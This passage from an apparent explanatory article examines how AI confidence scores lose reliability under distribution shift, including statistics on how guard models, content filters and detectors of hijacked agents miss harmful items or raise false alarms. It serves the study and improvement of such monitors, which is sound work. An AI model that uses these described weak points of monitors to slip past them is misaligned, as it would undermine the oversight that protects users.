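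Models gave the same answer more confidence when it appeared in their own turn, with all three ways of asking. Across the six open models, confidence rose by an average of 16 percentage points when measured by the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed smaller increases of 8, 11 and 22 points. Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers, making it a poorer guide to which answers were right.

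Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence for the answer. That would be reasonable if the model answered only when it had good grounds, but a model that must answer every question sometimes guesses. Putting the answer in the user's message reduced the problem but did not remove it. Only one of the four options can be correct, so their confidence figures should add up to 100 percent. The totals ranged from 135 to 243 percent when the user supplied the answers and from 198 to 315 percent when the model appeared to have given them, depending on how the model was asked.

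### Reasoning models point both ways

Reinforcement learning alone does not seem to explain overconfidence, because reasoning models usually go through more of it but are not consistently worse. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models did far better than chat models on their life-expectancy questions. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that turning reasoning on raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points on claims that users had built into their requests.

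In other tests, reasoning made models less reliable. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 data sets that included unanswerable questions. They found that training for reasoning made models worse at declining to answer, by 24 percent on average. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which longer reasoning lowered accuracy while confidence stayed high.

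The direction can differ between tasks for one model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence models state before and after solving a problem. Confidence generally fell after the attempt and calibration improved, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration became slightly worse on trivia and much worse on logic questions.

Fully trained models also differ in calibration more than a single cause would predict. Xie and colleagues tested five open models without further training. On the four tasks with fixed labels, GLM-4 (9 billion parameters) had a calibration error of 1.6 to 8.6 points, while Gemma 3 (4 billion) had an error of 15 to 36 points.

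## How can a change in the data turn a 1 percent error rate into 50 percent?

A model that was perfectly calibrated in testing can be badly wrong at 99 percent confidence once the data change.

Researchers usually classify distribution shifts by what changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines three kinds. In a covariate shift the inputs change, as when a vision model trained on daytime images runs at night. In a label shift the proportions of the right answers change, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same. In a concept shift the inputs stay the same and the right answers change, for example because a company bans something that its filter used to allow.

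A threshold selects outputs by score alone, so the error rate among near-certain outputs depends on how often outputs with a given score are correct after the data changes. That accuracy can drop for at least four reasons.

### A changed base rate

Suppose a detector scores each case's chance of being an attack as either 0.99 or 0.01. In a test with 5,000 attacks and 5,000 harmless cases, it gives 0.99 to 4,950 of the attacks and 50 of the harmless cases. One percent of these 5,000 alarms are false, as the score implies.

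In use, only 1 percent of cases are attacks. Among 10,000 cases, the detector flags 99 of the 100 attacks with 0.99 confidence. It still misjudges one harmless case in a hundred, so it also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless cases with the same confidence. Half of its alarms are now false. Its overall error rate is still 1 percent, because it made 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases (99 false alarms and one missed attack).

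The general rule uses odds, the probability that a case is positive divided by the probability that it is negative. If *b* is the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives

odds for this input = (P(input | positive) ÷ P(input | negative)) × (b ÷ (1 − b)).

If positives and negatives each look as they did before, the first factor stays the same when the base rate changes to *b′*. Dividing the new equation by the old one removes it:

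new odds = old odds × (b′ ÷ (1 − b′)) ÷ (b ÷ (1 − b)).

A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a case is positive. If half the cases were positive in the test but only 1 percent are positive in use, the odds become 99 × 1/99 = 1, a probability of 50 percent. If only 0.1 percent are positive in use, the odds become 99 × 1/999, or about 0.099, a probability of about 9 percent.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves an equivalent formula. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) handles more than two labels by multiplying each label's probability by its new share of cases divided by its old share, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates that even the best possible classifier, calibrated before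 the change, needs this correction afterward.

Balanced test data are common in medicine, where researchers often recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption behind the correction reasonable when the condition causes the model's input features, as a disease causes symptoms. The assumption fails if the new patients have milder cases, or if the people without the disease have other illnesses with similar symptoms.

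The error rate across all scores of 0.99 or higher is lower than the rate at exactly 0.99, because many of those scores are higher and rest on stronger evidence. Suppose half the alarms in the balanced test have a score of 0.99 and half have 0.999, so 0.55 percent of them are false. When the base rate falls to 1 percent, half of the alarms at 0.99 are false but only 9 percent of those at 0.999 are, and the combined error rate is 35 percent.

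The odds formula also works for all alarms above a threshold taken together. The table shows the share of these alarms that will be false in use, given the share that were false when half the cases were positive.

| Positive cases in use | If 1% of alarms were false in the test | If 0.5% were | If 0.1% were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 83% | 50% |

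The same change makes near-certain negative outputs more reliable. The detector in the example misses one attack among the 9,802 cases it labels harmless, an error rate of about 0.01 percent.

### Weaker evidence at the same score

Blurred photographs or a noisy microphone make a task harder. A model would stay calibrated if its confidence fell as much as its accuracy, but confidence often falls less. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse under distribution shift even where accuracy partly holds up.

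The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is a convenient measure of evidence, because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Suppose the true log-odds after a change are the scored log-odds divided by 1.5. For a score of 0.99:

1. The scored odds are 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99, and ln 99 ≈ 4.60.
2. Dividing by 1.5 gives about 3.06.
3. The true odds are e^3.06, or about 21.4.
4. The true probability is 21.4 ÷ 22.4, or about 95.5 percent.

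At a score of 0.99, the error rate is 4.5 percent instead of 1 percent. The relative increase is larger at higher scores. The error rate nearly doubles at 0.9, from 10 to about 19 percent, and rises tenfold at 0.999, from 0.1 to 1 percent.

Noise can produce exactly this pattern. Suppose positives and negatives are equally common and their scored log-odds follow bell curves with the same spread, centred at 4.5 and −4.5. If noise raises the variance of both curves by half without moving their centres, the true log-odds become the scored ones divided by 1.5. About 49 percent of positives still score at least 0.99, but the share of negatives that do so rises from 0.12 to 0.66 percent. The error rate among all cases scored at least 0.99 therefore rises from about 0.25 to 1.3 percent. Real damage to the data is rarely this uniform and may weaken the evidence far more for some cases than for others.

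With two labels, dividing the log-odds by 1.5 is the same as temperature scaling with *T* = 1.5. A team could therefore fix this fault by adjusting one number, but it would need labeled cases from the new data to find the right value.

Weaker evidence alone causes a 50 percent error rate only if the loss is severe, but it adds to the effect of a changed base rate. Moving from 50 to 1 percent positives subtracts 4.60 from the log-odds. If weaker evidence has already lowered the log-odds at a score of 0.99 to 3.06, the result is 3.06 − 4.60 = −1.54, so only about 18 percent of these outputs are right.

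### A changed mix of cases

In the earlier example of 100,000 near-certain outputs, 0.1 percent of those from ordinary cases and 60 percent of those from misleading cases were wrong. If the misleading share is *w*, the error rate of the whole is

0.001 × (1 − w) + 0.6 × w.

If the share of misleading cases among the near-certain outputs grows from 2 to 10 percent, the error rate rises from 1.3 to 6.1 percent, even though the model's error rate on each kind of case stays the same. Out of 100,000 such outputs, 90 errors would then come from ordinary cases and 6,000 from misleading ones. For the error rate to reach 50 percent, about 83 percent of the near-certain outputs would have to come from misleading cases. That could happen if someone finds out which inputs mislead the model and sends mostly those.

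The error rate depends on the share of misleading cases among near-certain outputs, which can differ from their share of all cases. If only a small fraction of misleading cases pass the threshold, they can become much more common overall before they raise the error rate above it by much.

Correcting for a changed base rate doesn't help when the proportion of positives hasn't changed. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors that look for AI agents under an attacker's control, with thresholds set to catch 80 percent of attacks rather than thresholds of 0.99. With attacks held at 2 percent of cases, 11.7 percent of one detector's alarms were true when all the other cases were ordinary. Only 3.9 percent were true when all the other cases were "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. The number of false alarms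 per true one rose from about 8 to about 25.

One response is to treat each label as a collection of hidden subgroups. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* assumes that all the change in the data comes from subgroups growing or shrinking, and uses unlabeled new data to adjust the classifier's outputs for this change. The method requires the subgroups to differ in a way it can detect.

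### Inputs of no known kind

A classifier that can output only the ten digits will label a photograph of a shoe as a digit. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, point out that a classifier is always wrong on inputs whose true label is not on its list. They call these inputs "label-shifted", which is not the usual meaning of label shift. If such inputs produce 1 percent of the outputs above the threshold, and 1 percent of the other outputs above it are wrong, the error rate is about 2 percent. The error rate reaches 50 percent when such inputs produce about half of the outputs above the threshold.

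Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network is highly confident about inputs far from its training data, where one might hope it would be unsure. The network's basic unit, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units is piecewise linear, which means that it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat borders, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

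Take any input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never comes back to it. After a finite number of crossings the line therefore enters a last region and stays there for good. From then on, the logit of each label *k* is

logit of k = α × (slope of k) + (constant of k).

As α grows, the lead of the label whose score has the steepest slope grows without limit. With two labels, a lead of 4.6 is enough for a probability of 0.99. For almost every direction, the highest class probability approaches 1, provided no two labels have identical linear parts in a region. Identical linear parts would be very unusual in a trained network.

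Temperature scaling can't prevent this. Dividing the logits by 2 halves the lead, but an input about twice as far away restores it.

Hein and colleagues tried the construction on random noise. For a digit classifier, multiplying the noise by 1.5 was typically enough to reach 99.9 percent confidence. For three networks trained on colour images, the typical factor was between 8 and 28. The theorem requires unlimited inputs, so it does not strictly cover images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Most of the scaled inputs exceeded that maximum and were not valid images. But when they moved the values back into the permitted range, the networks' confidence was still above 95 percent on about 99 percent or more of the noise images.

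They then trained networks to be unsure about noise and the most misleading variations of it. The factor needed for the digit classifier rose to about 3 × 10^15, so the problem should not arise in practice for that kind of input. For one of the colour-image networks, the factor stayed at 9.9, but none of its noise images produced more than 95 percent confidence once the values were back in range.

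The theorem does not carry over directly to current language models. Their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which cannot be multiplied by a large number. The models also usually rescale their internal activity just before the output, and *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that this keeps the final internal representation within fixed bounds. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such step keeps the average output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded, however far the input is from the training data. It also shows that the design alone does not guarantee this, because the proof depends on how training proceeds. A bound also does not prevent 99 percent confidence if it allows a lead of more than 4.6.

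### Which changes are visible in the scores?

A new base rate is the only one of the four changes that a team can measure from the scores alone, and only if the team already knows that nothing else has changed. Saerens and colleagues start with the old base rate, correct every score, take the average of the corrected scores as the new base rate, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. In a test where the true rate had fallen from 50 to 10 percent, their average estimate was 14.7 percent. With that estimate, a score of 0.99 would appear to have an error rate of 5.5 percent, when the correct figure is 8.3 percent. The method also needs scores that were calibrated before the base rate changed. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) note in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that modern networks do not produce such scores without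 recalibration.

The same scores can fit very different error rates. In the attack example, the share of cases with a score of 0.99 fell from 50 to about 2 percent. If attacks have become rare but otherwise look the same, half of those alarms are false. If instead suspicious-looking inputs have become rare but each is as likely to be an attack as before, only 1 percent of the alarms are false. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove more generally in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that without assumptions about the kind of shift, no method can determine accuracy from unlabeled new data, however much of it there is.

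When data changes, assuming the wrong cause can give a worse estimate of a model's performance than assuming that performance stayed the same. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, simulated two reasons why customers of a music service might appear less active: they really were, or a fault in the data had replaced half of the activity records with zeros. They then estimated how well a model still predicted cancellations, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of cancellations found. A method that assumes a real change in customers misestimated F1 by 0.01 when customers had changed and by 0.16 when the data was faulty. With the faulty data, assuming that performance had not changed gave an error of only 0.09.

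The other three changes can be even harder to detect. Weaker evidence may widen the spread of scores, but so may a larger number of clear cases. Misleading cases have, by definition, the same scores above the threshold as ordinary ones. Unfamiliar inputs with low scores fall below the threshold, and those with high scores have the same scores as other near-certain cases, so a team has to examine the inputs themselves to find them. Agreement among models is not a safe substitute, since *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that it can rise under distribution shift even when the predictions are consistently wrong.

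A few labeled cases are enough to detect the largest changes. If half of the alarms are false, the chance that ten randomly chosen ones are all correct is about 0.1 percent, compared with about 90 percent if 1 percent are false. Distinguishing a 1 percent error rate from a 2 percent rate takes hundreds of labels, and they have to come from the new data.

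## How far has the error rate risen in measured cases of distribution shift?

When researchers moved a small language model from company filings to news articles, the error rate among its most confident outputs rose from under 2 percent to between 15 and 25 percent. Some other changes in the data raised the error rate far more, while others raised it very little because confidence fell along with accuracy.

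None of the experiments below used a threshold of exactly 99 percent. They report results at a 90 percent threshold, for a fixed share of the most confident outputs, or as averages that set a minimum for the error rate.

### Damaged photographs

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of how changes in data affect confidence. They trained classifiers on the ordinary photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on 80 damaged versions of each test set, covering 16 kinds of damage, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity.

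The researchers tried several ways to keep confidence in line with accuracy. Temperature scaling used a value of *T* chosen on undamaged data. The ensemble averaged the probabilities from ten separately trained networks. Dropout averaged many predictions from a single network, with random parts switched off each time. They ran the same comparison on a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, after randomly replacing some of the features in each record.

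The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points. Each cell gives the median over the changed versions of the data, followed by the level that the worst quarter reached or exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 8.5 / 11.6 |
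| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undamaged and mildly damaged images, but its calibration error became much larger as the damage increased. On the advertising data, it was worse than no correction. The method adjusts every output using the same *T*, which stays fixed when the data change.

Ensembles did best on the damaged photographs. The average of ten networks' probabilities can reach 0.99 only if every network gives the label at least 0.90, and networks trained on the same photographs can still give different probabilities for a badly blurred one. Five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under heavy damage, which suggests that the benefit came from averaging rather than from extra size. But on the advertising data, the ensemble's calibration error was no lower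 than the uncorrected model's.

### Inputs that belong to no known class

The same researchers tested classifiers on inputs for which every available label was wrong. Most of the methods they tried on a handwritten-digit classifier produced high-confidence predictions for images that contained no digits.

One test on bacteria comes close to giving an error rate above a fixed threshold. Researchers trained networks to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from stretches of DNA, and the networks were right about 80 percent of the time on new sequences from those ten. The researchers then mixed in sequences from 60 other kinds. Among outputs with a class probability of 0.9 or more, even the best method, an ensemble, was right less than 65 percent of the time, which is an error rate of over 35 percent.

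Most of those errors probably came from the unknown bacteria. If the ensemble was right on 95 percent of the known bacteria above the threshold, at least 31 percent of all outputs above it must have been for unknown bacteria. The 35 percent figure depends on how many unknown bacteria the test contained, so the same rate shouldn't be expected elsewhere.

### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

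Much newer and larger networks have the same weakness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. A simple classifier uses these numbers to choose a label, such as a type of land use. Eight of the encoders had been trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and the last used random filters. The researchers trained the classifiers on clean images from four data sets and tested them on images with artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur, each at five levels.

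Average accuracy fell from 84 percent on clean images to 34 percent at the third level of cloud and 15 percent at the fifth. Confidence fell much less, so almost every model became overconfident.

Lehmann and colleagues counted an image as a confident error if the classifier was wrong, its confidence was above 0.9, and the damage had moved the encoder's output by more than the median distance. These errors averaged 9.9 percent of all test images across 15 encoders, with averages of about 14 percent for encoders trained on satellite images and 6 percent for those trained on ordinary photographs.

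The 9.9 percent is a share of all images, so the error rate among images given confidence above 0.9 was at least that high on average. If half the images had confidence that high, the rate was at least about 20 percent. The count also leaves out confident errors on images whose encoding moved less.

At the heaviest level of noise, about 90 percent or more of TerraMind's outputs with confidence above 0.9 were wrong, assuming its calibration error came entirely from overconfidence. TerraMind, one of the encoders trained on satellite data, had an expected calibration error of 90 points, so under that assumption its average confidence was 90 points above its accuracy. If 10 percent of its outputs were right, every output had 100 percent confidence and 90 percent were wrong. If 5 percent were right, average confidence was 95 percent, so at least half the outputs had confidence above 0.9, and at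 most a tenth of those were right. Noise that heavy leaves little to recognise, and average accuracy across the encoders was 8 percent, but a useful confidence score would have fallen as well.

Lehmann and colleagues also measured how much accuracy rises when a team rejects the tenth of outputs with the lowest confidence. The gain shrank toward zero as the damage increased, partly because of arithmetic. Rejecting a tenth of outputs can raise accuracy by up to 9.3 points when a model is right 84 percent of the time, but by at most 1.7 points when it is right 15 percent of the time.

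The arithmetic doesn't explain the gains below zero for three encoders under noise and for the random filters under cloud, where the rejected outputs were right more often than the accepted ones. It also doesn't explain why ranking by confidence became so much worse than a perfect ranking. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the error rate exceeded that of a perfect ranking by 3.8 points on clean images and by 18.7 points at the third level of cloud.

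Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not reduce the satellite encoders' average calibration error at the third level of cloud, where it went from 40.0 to 40.3 points. Ensembles also helped less than they had in 2019, and at the heaviest level of cloud they made calibration slightly worse for six of the 15 encoders tested. Each ensemble consisted of five simple classifiers on top of one encoder, so all five received the same misleading numbers.

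### Tissue images from another hospital

Artificial clouds and blur only approximate the changes that occur when a model is in use. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* includes a real change, in which a classifier that looks for cancer in tissue images was tested on images from a hospital system that was not in its training data.

The comparison is with an ideal system that accepts all its correct outputs before any wrong one. If a classifier is right on 80 percent of cases, the ideal system can accept 80 percent of them with no errors. If it has to accept 90 percent, its accuracy on those cases is 80 ÷ 90, or about 89 percent. The actual classifier is always somewhat less accurate than the ideal system when both accept the same share of cases, and the difference measures the extra errors it accepts because it is more confident in some wrong outputs than in some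 correct ones.

The difference grew with each of the three levels of damage shown for CIFAR-10 photographs. It also grew on the images from the other hospital, though the paper presents this result only as a curve. The wider difference doesn't prove that confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because lower overall accuracy alone can widen it.

### Financial text

Studies of language models offer better evidence of how error rates change after a shift, although the most detailed one used small models. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained models to find the names of people, organizations and places in company filings. They then tested the models on financial news and general tweets, without further training or calibration.

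One of the models was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which writes out the names it finds. It made a mistake in 34.3 percent of the sentences from filings, but in under 2 percent of the 40 percent of sentences with the highest confidence. In news articles, it made a mistake in 58.8 percent of all sentences and in about 15 to 25 percent of a small group with the highest confidence. About 95 percent of the tweets contained a mistake, and no confidence score could pick out a usefully large group of correct ones. (The researchers ranked each test set separately, so these figures compare shares of the output, not a single fixed threshold.)

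The drop in the error rate from 34.3 to under 2 percent in filings makes the model look better than it was. The model found only about a third of the names in the filings but still got two thirds of the sentences right, so many sentences must have contained no names. The 40 percent of sentences with the fewest errors may be mostly ones where the model correctly found no names. Among the names it did extract, the 60 percent with the highest confidence were wrong 44 percent of the time in filings, 59 percent in news and 57 percent in tweets.

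BERT, an older kind of model that labels each word instead of writing text, did much better on filings, where only 1.3 percent of the most confident half of its extracted names were wrong. In news articles, 39.1 percent of all the names it extracted were right. Even if all of those were in the most confident half, they would make up only 78 percent of it, so at least 22 percent of that half was wrong. The same calculation gives at least 30 percent for tweets.

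Zheng and colleagues also found that the output format can keep scores high on unfamiliar text. Qwen wrote its results in a fixed format full of brackets and field labels, and once it had learned the format, it gave those tokens a probability near 1 whatever the input. The average probability of the whole output therefore stayed above 0.9 on tweets, even when the answer was wrong. Counting only the tokens in the names raised the AUROC on tweets from 0.63 to 0.72.

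The other reason affects agreement among repeated answers. On news and tweets, accuracy dropped in the highest band of agreement instead of continuing to rise. In tweets, the model repeatedly mistook prominent capitalized words for names, making the same mistake in all five samples. The expected calibration error of the agreement score is an average and did not show this problem. It was 10.0 points on tweets, lower than the 11.6 points on filings.

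### Specialist medicine

Larger and newer models have trouble when the questions get harder. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined systems that search the medical literature only when a model's confidence in its own answer is low. The study tested five large models from Chinese companies on 200 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 200 questions for specialists, and asked the models to state their confidence.

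| Model | Wrong, licensing exam | Wrong, specialist questions | AUROC, licensing exam | AUROC, specialist questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 5.5% | 42.5% | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 5.0% | 55.0% | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.0% | 69.0% | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.0% | 59.0% | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 9.0% | 69.5% | 0.46 | 0.49 |

When the AUROC is near 0.5, answers above a confidence threshold are wrong about as often as all answers. On the licensing exam, GLM-5.1's more confident answers were probably wrong less than 5 percent of the time. On the specialist questions, answers above a threshold would have been wrong near 55 percent of the time, though this estimate is rough because a small group of the most confident answers could still be reliable.

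The main experiment used an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, with access to its token probabilities. On 500 specialist questions, the model was right 14.8 percent of the time, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.51). On a sample of 200 of these questions, scores based on token probability did worse than chance (AUROC 0.39), but the sample had only about 30 right answers, so this result may be due to luck. Searching the literature would have helped most on the specialist questions, raising accuracy by 11.2 points, but the model's confidence was almost useless for deciding when to search.

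None of five methods for repairing the scores, including one that gives more weight to questions resembling the licensing exam, raised the AUROC on specialist questions above 0.507.

### New languages, later events and longer inputs

The evidence is thinner for these three kinds of change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) split mathematical questions in eight languages into groups, such as Romance and non-Romance languages, then calibrated confidence on one group and tested it on the other. Its best method had an average calibration error of 8 points, compared with 14 for raw token probabilities. These averages don't show the error rate for near-certain answers.

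The clearest evidence on longer inputs still comes from Sánchez's folder of documents, where irrelevant files roughly doubled Fable 5's error rate on answers given with 90 percent confidence or more. Error rates were high on Nel's forecasting questions about later events, but the results don't show how much the passage of time added.

### The measured changes together

A blank cell means the study gives no figure. The "at least" figures and the one for TerraMind are the minimums calculated above from reported averages.

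| Study | Change in the data | Outputs counted | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | 60 unknown kinds of bacteria added | Class probability of 0.9 or more | | Over 35% |
| Lehmann and colleagues, 15 encoders | Clouds, noise or blur | Class probability above 0.9 | | At least 9.9% |
| Lehmann and colleagues, TerraMind | Heaviest noise | Class probability above 0.9 | | About 90% or more |
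| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Filings to news | Most confident sentences | Under 2% | 15–25% |
| Zheng and colleagues, BERT | Filings to news | Most confident half of names | 1.3% | At least 22% |
| Zheng and colleagues, BERT | Filings to tweets | Most confident half of names | 1.3% | At least 30% |
| She and colleagues, GLM-5.1 | Licensing exam to specialist questions | All answers | 5% | 55% |

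Researchers tend to choose changes that they expect to cause trouble, so these rows overstate what an ordinary change in the data would do.

### When confidence falls along with accuracy

Motion blur was far less harmful to the satellite classifiers than cloud or noise. At the third level of blur, average accuracy fell from 84 to 66 percent, but the average calibration error of the encoders trained on ordinary photographs rose only from about 4 to 7 points, so their confidence must have fallen nearly as far as their accuracy. The best of them, ViT-L/16, had a calibration error of 4 points. These figures are averages, so the near-certain outputs may have done somewhat better or worse.

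A threshold can also fail under distribution shift by rejecting every answer, which produces no confident errors. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes thresholds meant to keep the error rate at or below 10 percent. When the researchers applied a threshold set on difficult exam questions to a different set of science questions, none of the Qwen and Gemma models' answers passed.

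Labels from the new data can restore some coverage, but 25 are too few. A system with a 10 percent error rate would still get all 25 answers right 7 percent of the time (0.9^25), which is more than the 5 percent that the method allows.

Training a model to report its confidence can also help on unfamiliar tasks. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after working through math problems. The larger model had a calibration error of 2.5 points on graduate-level science questions, which the training did not include, but 11.1 points on trivia. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that temperature scaling left the highest confidence bands overconfident on shifted data, while a method that trains the model itself brought confidence close to accuracy.

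Using a separate model to estimate confidence has been less dependable. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), small classifiers that use a model's internal activity, and second models that assess its answers, improved calibration on familiar tasks but not consistently on code or factual questions. Training one model to produce both the confidence and the answer worked better in the same paper.

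### What separates the two outcomes

Confidence seems to fall when a change weakens the cues the model relies on, and to stay high when the cues remain but their meaning changes. For example, the invented countries in Wagner's test lowered the model's confidence. Capital letters, which had marked names in company filings, also appeared in the tweets that Zheng and colleagues used, and the model kept extracting capitalized words.

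The satellite study gives some support to this explanation. Lehmann and colleagues measured how similar each encoder's output was for clean and damaged images, on a scale where 1 means the overall pattern is unchanged. Encoders trained on satellite images averaged 0.82, and those trained on ordinary photographs averaged 0.61. The satellite-trained group lost just as much accuracy, but its confidence changed less with the damage and it made more than twice as many of the confident errors described above. If the encoder's output hardly changes, the confidence of the classifier that uses it is unlikely to fall much.

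This is a correlation among 15 encoders, and Panopticon is the one clear exception. Its output also changed little, at 0.79, but only about 3 percent of its test images produced such errors, the lowest share of any encoder. The two groups also differ in design, size and training method, so the type of training image may not be the cause.

Calibration on clean images barely predicted which encoders would be well calibrated under cloud. The rank correlation between calibration on clean images and at the third level of cloud was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Swin-Tiny had the highest calibration error of all 16 encoders on clean images, at 6.4 points, but the lowest at the third level of cloud, at 9 points. Temperature scaling on clean images then raised its error under cloud from 9 to about 16 points. Swin-Tiny was probably underconfident on clean images, and the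 scaling removed the underconfidence that had limited its error under cloud.

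## What do confident errors mean for monitors and filters?

A filter can be right about 99.98 percent of the items it passes as safe and still let through a fifth of all harmful items. This can happen when harmful items are rare, even if the filter's confidence scores are perfectly calibrated and the data haven't changed.

### One filter and a million posts

Suppose 1,000 of a million posts are harmful. A filter catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,000.

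| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 999 | 1,799 |
| Passed as safe | 200 | 998,001 | 998,201 |

Of the filter's 1,799 flags, 999 (56 percent) are wrong, so its precision, the share of flags that are right, is only 44 percent. Of the 998,201 posts it passes as safe, 200 are harmful, an error rate of 0.02 percent. Its recall, the share of harmful posts that it flags, is 80 percent.

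Overall accuracy is even less useful than the error rate of the "safe" verdicts. The filter makes 1,199 mistakes in a million, an accuracy of 99.88 percent. A filter that flagged nothing would make only 1,000 mistakes, an accuracy of 99.9 percent.

The next table keeps the 999 false flags and changes only the recall.

| Recall | Harmful posts passed | Error rate among "safe" verdicts | Share of flags that are wrong |
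|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.10% | 100% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.05% | 67% |
| 80% | 200 | 0.02% | 56% |
| 95% | 50 | 0.005% | 51% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.001% | 50% |

Every row meets a 99 percent standard for "safe" verdicts, even the first, where the filter catches nothing. When 0.1 percent of posts are harmful, anyone could be 99.9 percent confident that a post is safe without reading it. Confident "safe" verdicts therefore need a separate measure, the share of harmful posts missed.

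Better recall does little to reduce the share of flags that are wrong. To get that share down to 1 percent while catching 800 harmful posts, the filter could wrongly flag only about eight of the 999,000 harmless posts, or one in 125,000.

Measuring how much harm a filter misses requires reviewing many posts. Only about one in 5,000 of the posts it passes is harmful, so a random check of 299 would usually find none. A check of 50,000 would find about ten. Finding ten would be consistent with a total of about 96 to 367 harmful posts among all those passed, or a recall of 69 to 89 percent. These ranges assume that reviewers recognise every harmful post they see.

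### Calibration of moderation models

Many AI companies use guard models, which are language models that label a user's request or another model's answer as safe or unsafe. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. They took the token probabilities of the two labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and rescaled them to add up to 1. The models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

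The table gives the average expected calibration error in percentage points, with the lowest and highest benchmark results in brackets. It leaves out a separate benchmark of attacks.

| Model | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 (9.0–68.1) | 22.7 (14.2–29.1) |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9 (12.2–34.7) | 23.2 (12.8–29.9) |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1 (7.6–33.4) | 24.0 (11.1–32.3) |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 22.7 (8.0–50.5) | 26.1 (18.1–30.9) |
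| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 22.0 (8.2–59.4) | 19.4 (15.2–25.6) |
| WildGuard | 14.4 (4.4–33.8) | 18.8 (12.8–23.3) |
| HarmBench-Llama | | 28.0 (15.1–52.5) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | | 17.8 (13.1–25.6) |
| MD-Judge | | 11.4 (7.7–17.7) |

Even the best average calibration errors, 14.4 points for requests and 11.4 for answers, are far too large for a 99 percent threshold to mean that at least 99 percent of the verdicts above it are right. On one widely used set of requests, most of the verdicts from Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90 and 100 percent. Calibration error alone doesn't show how often the verdicts at 99 percent were wrong.

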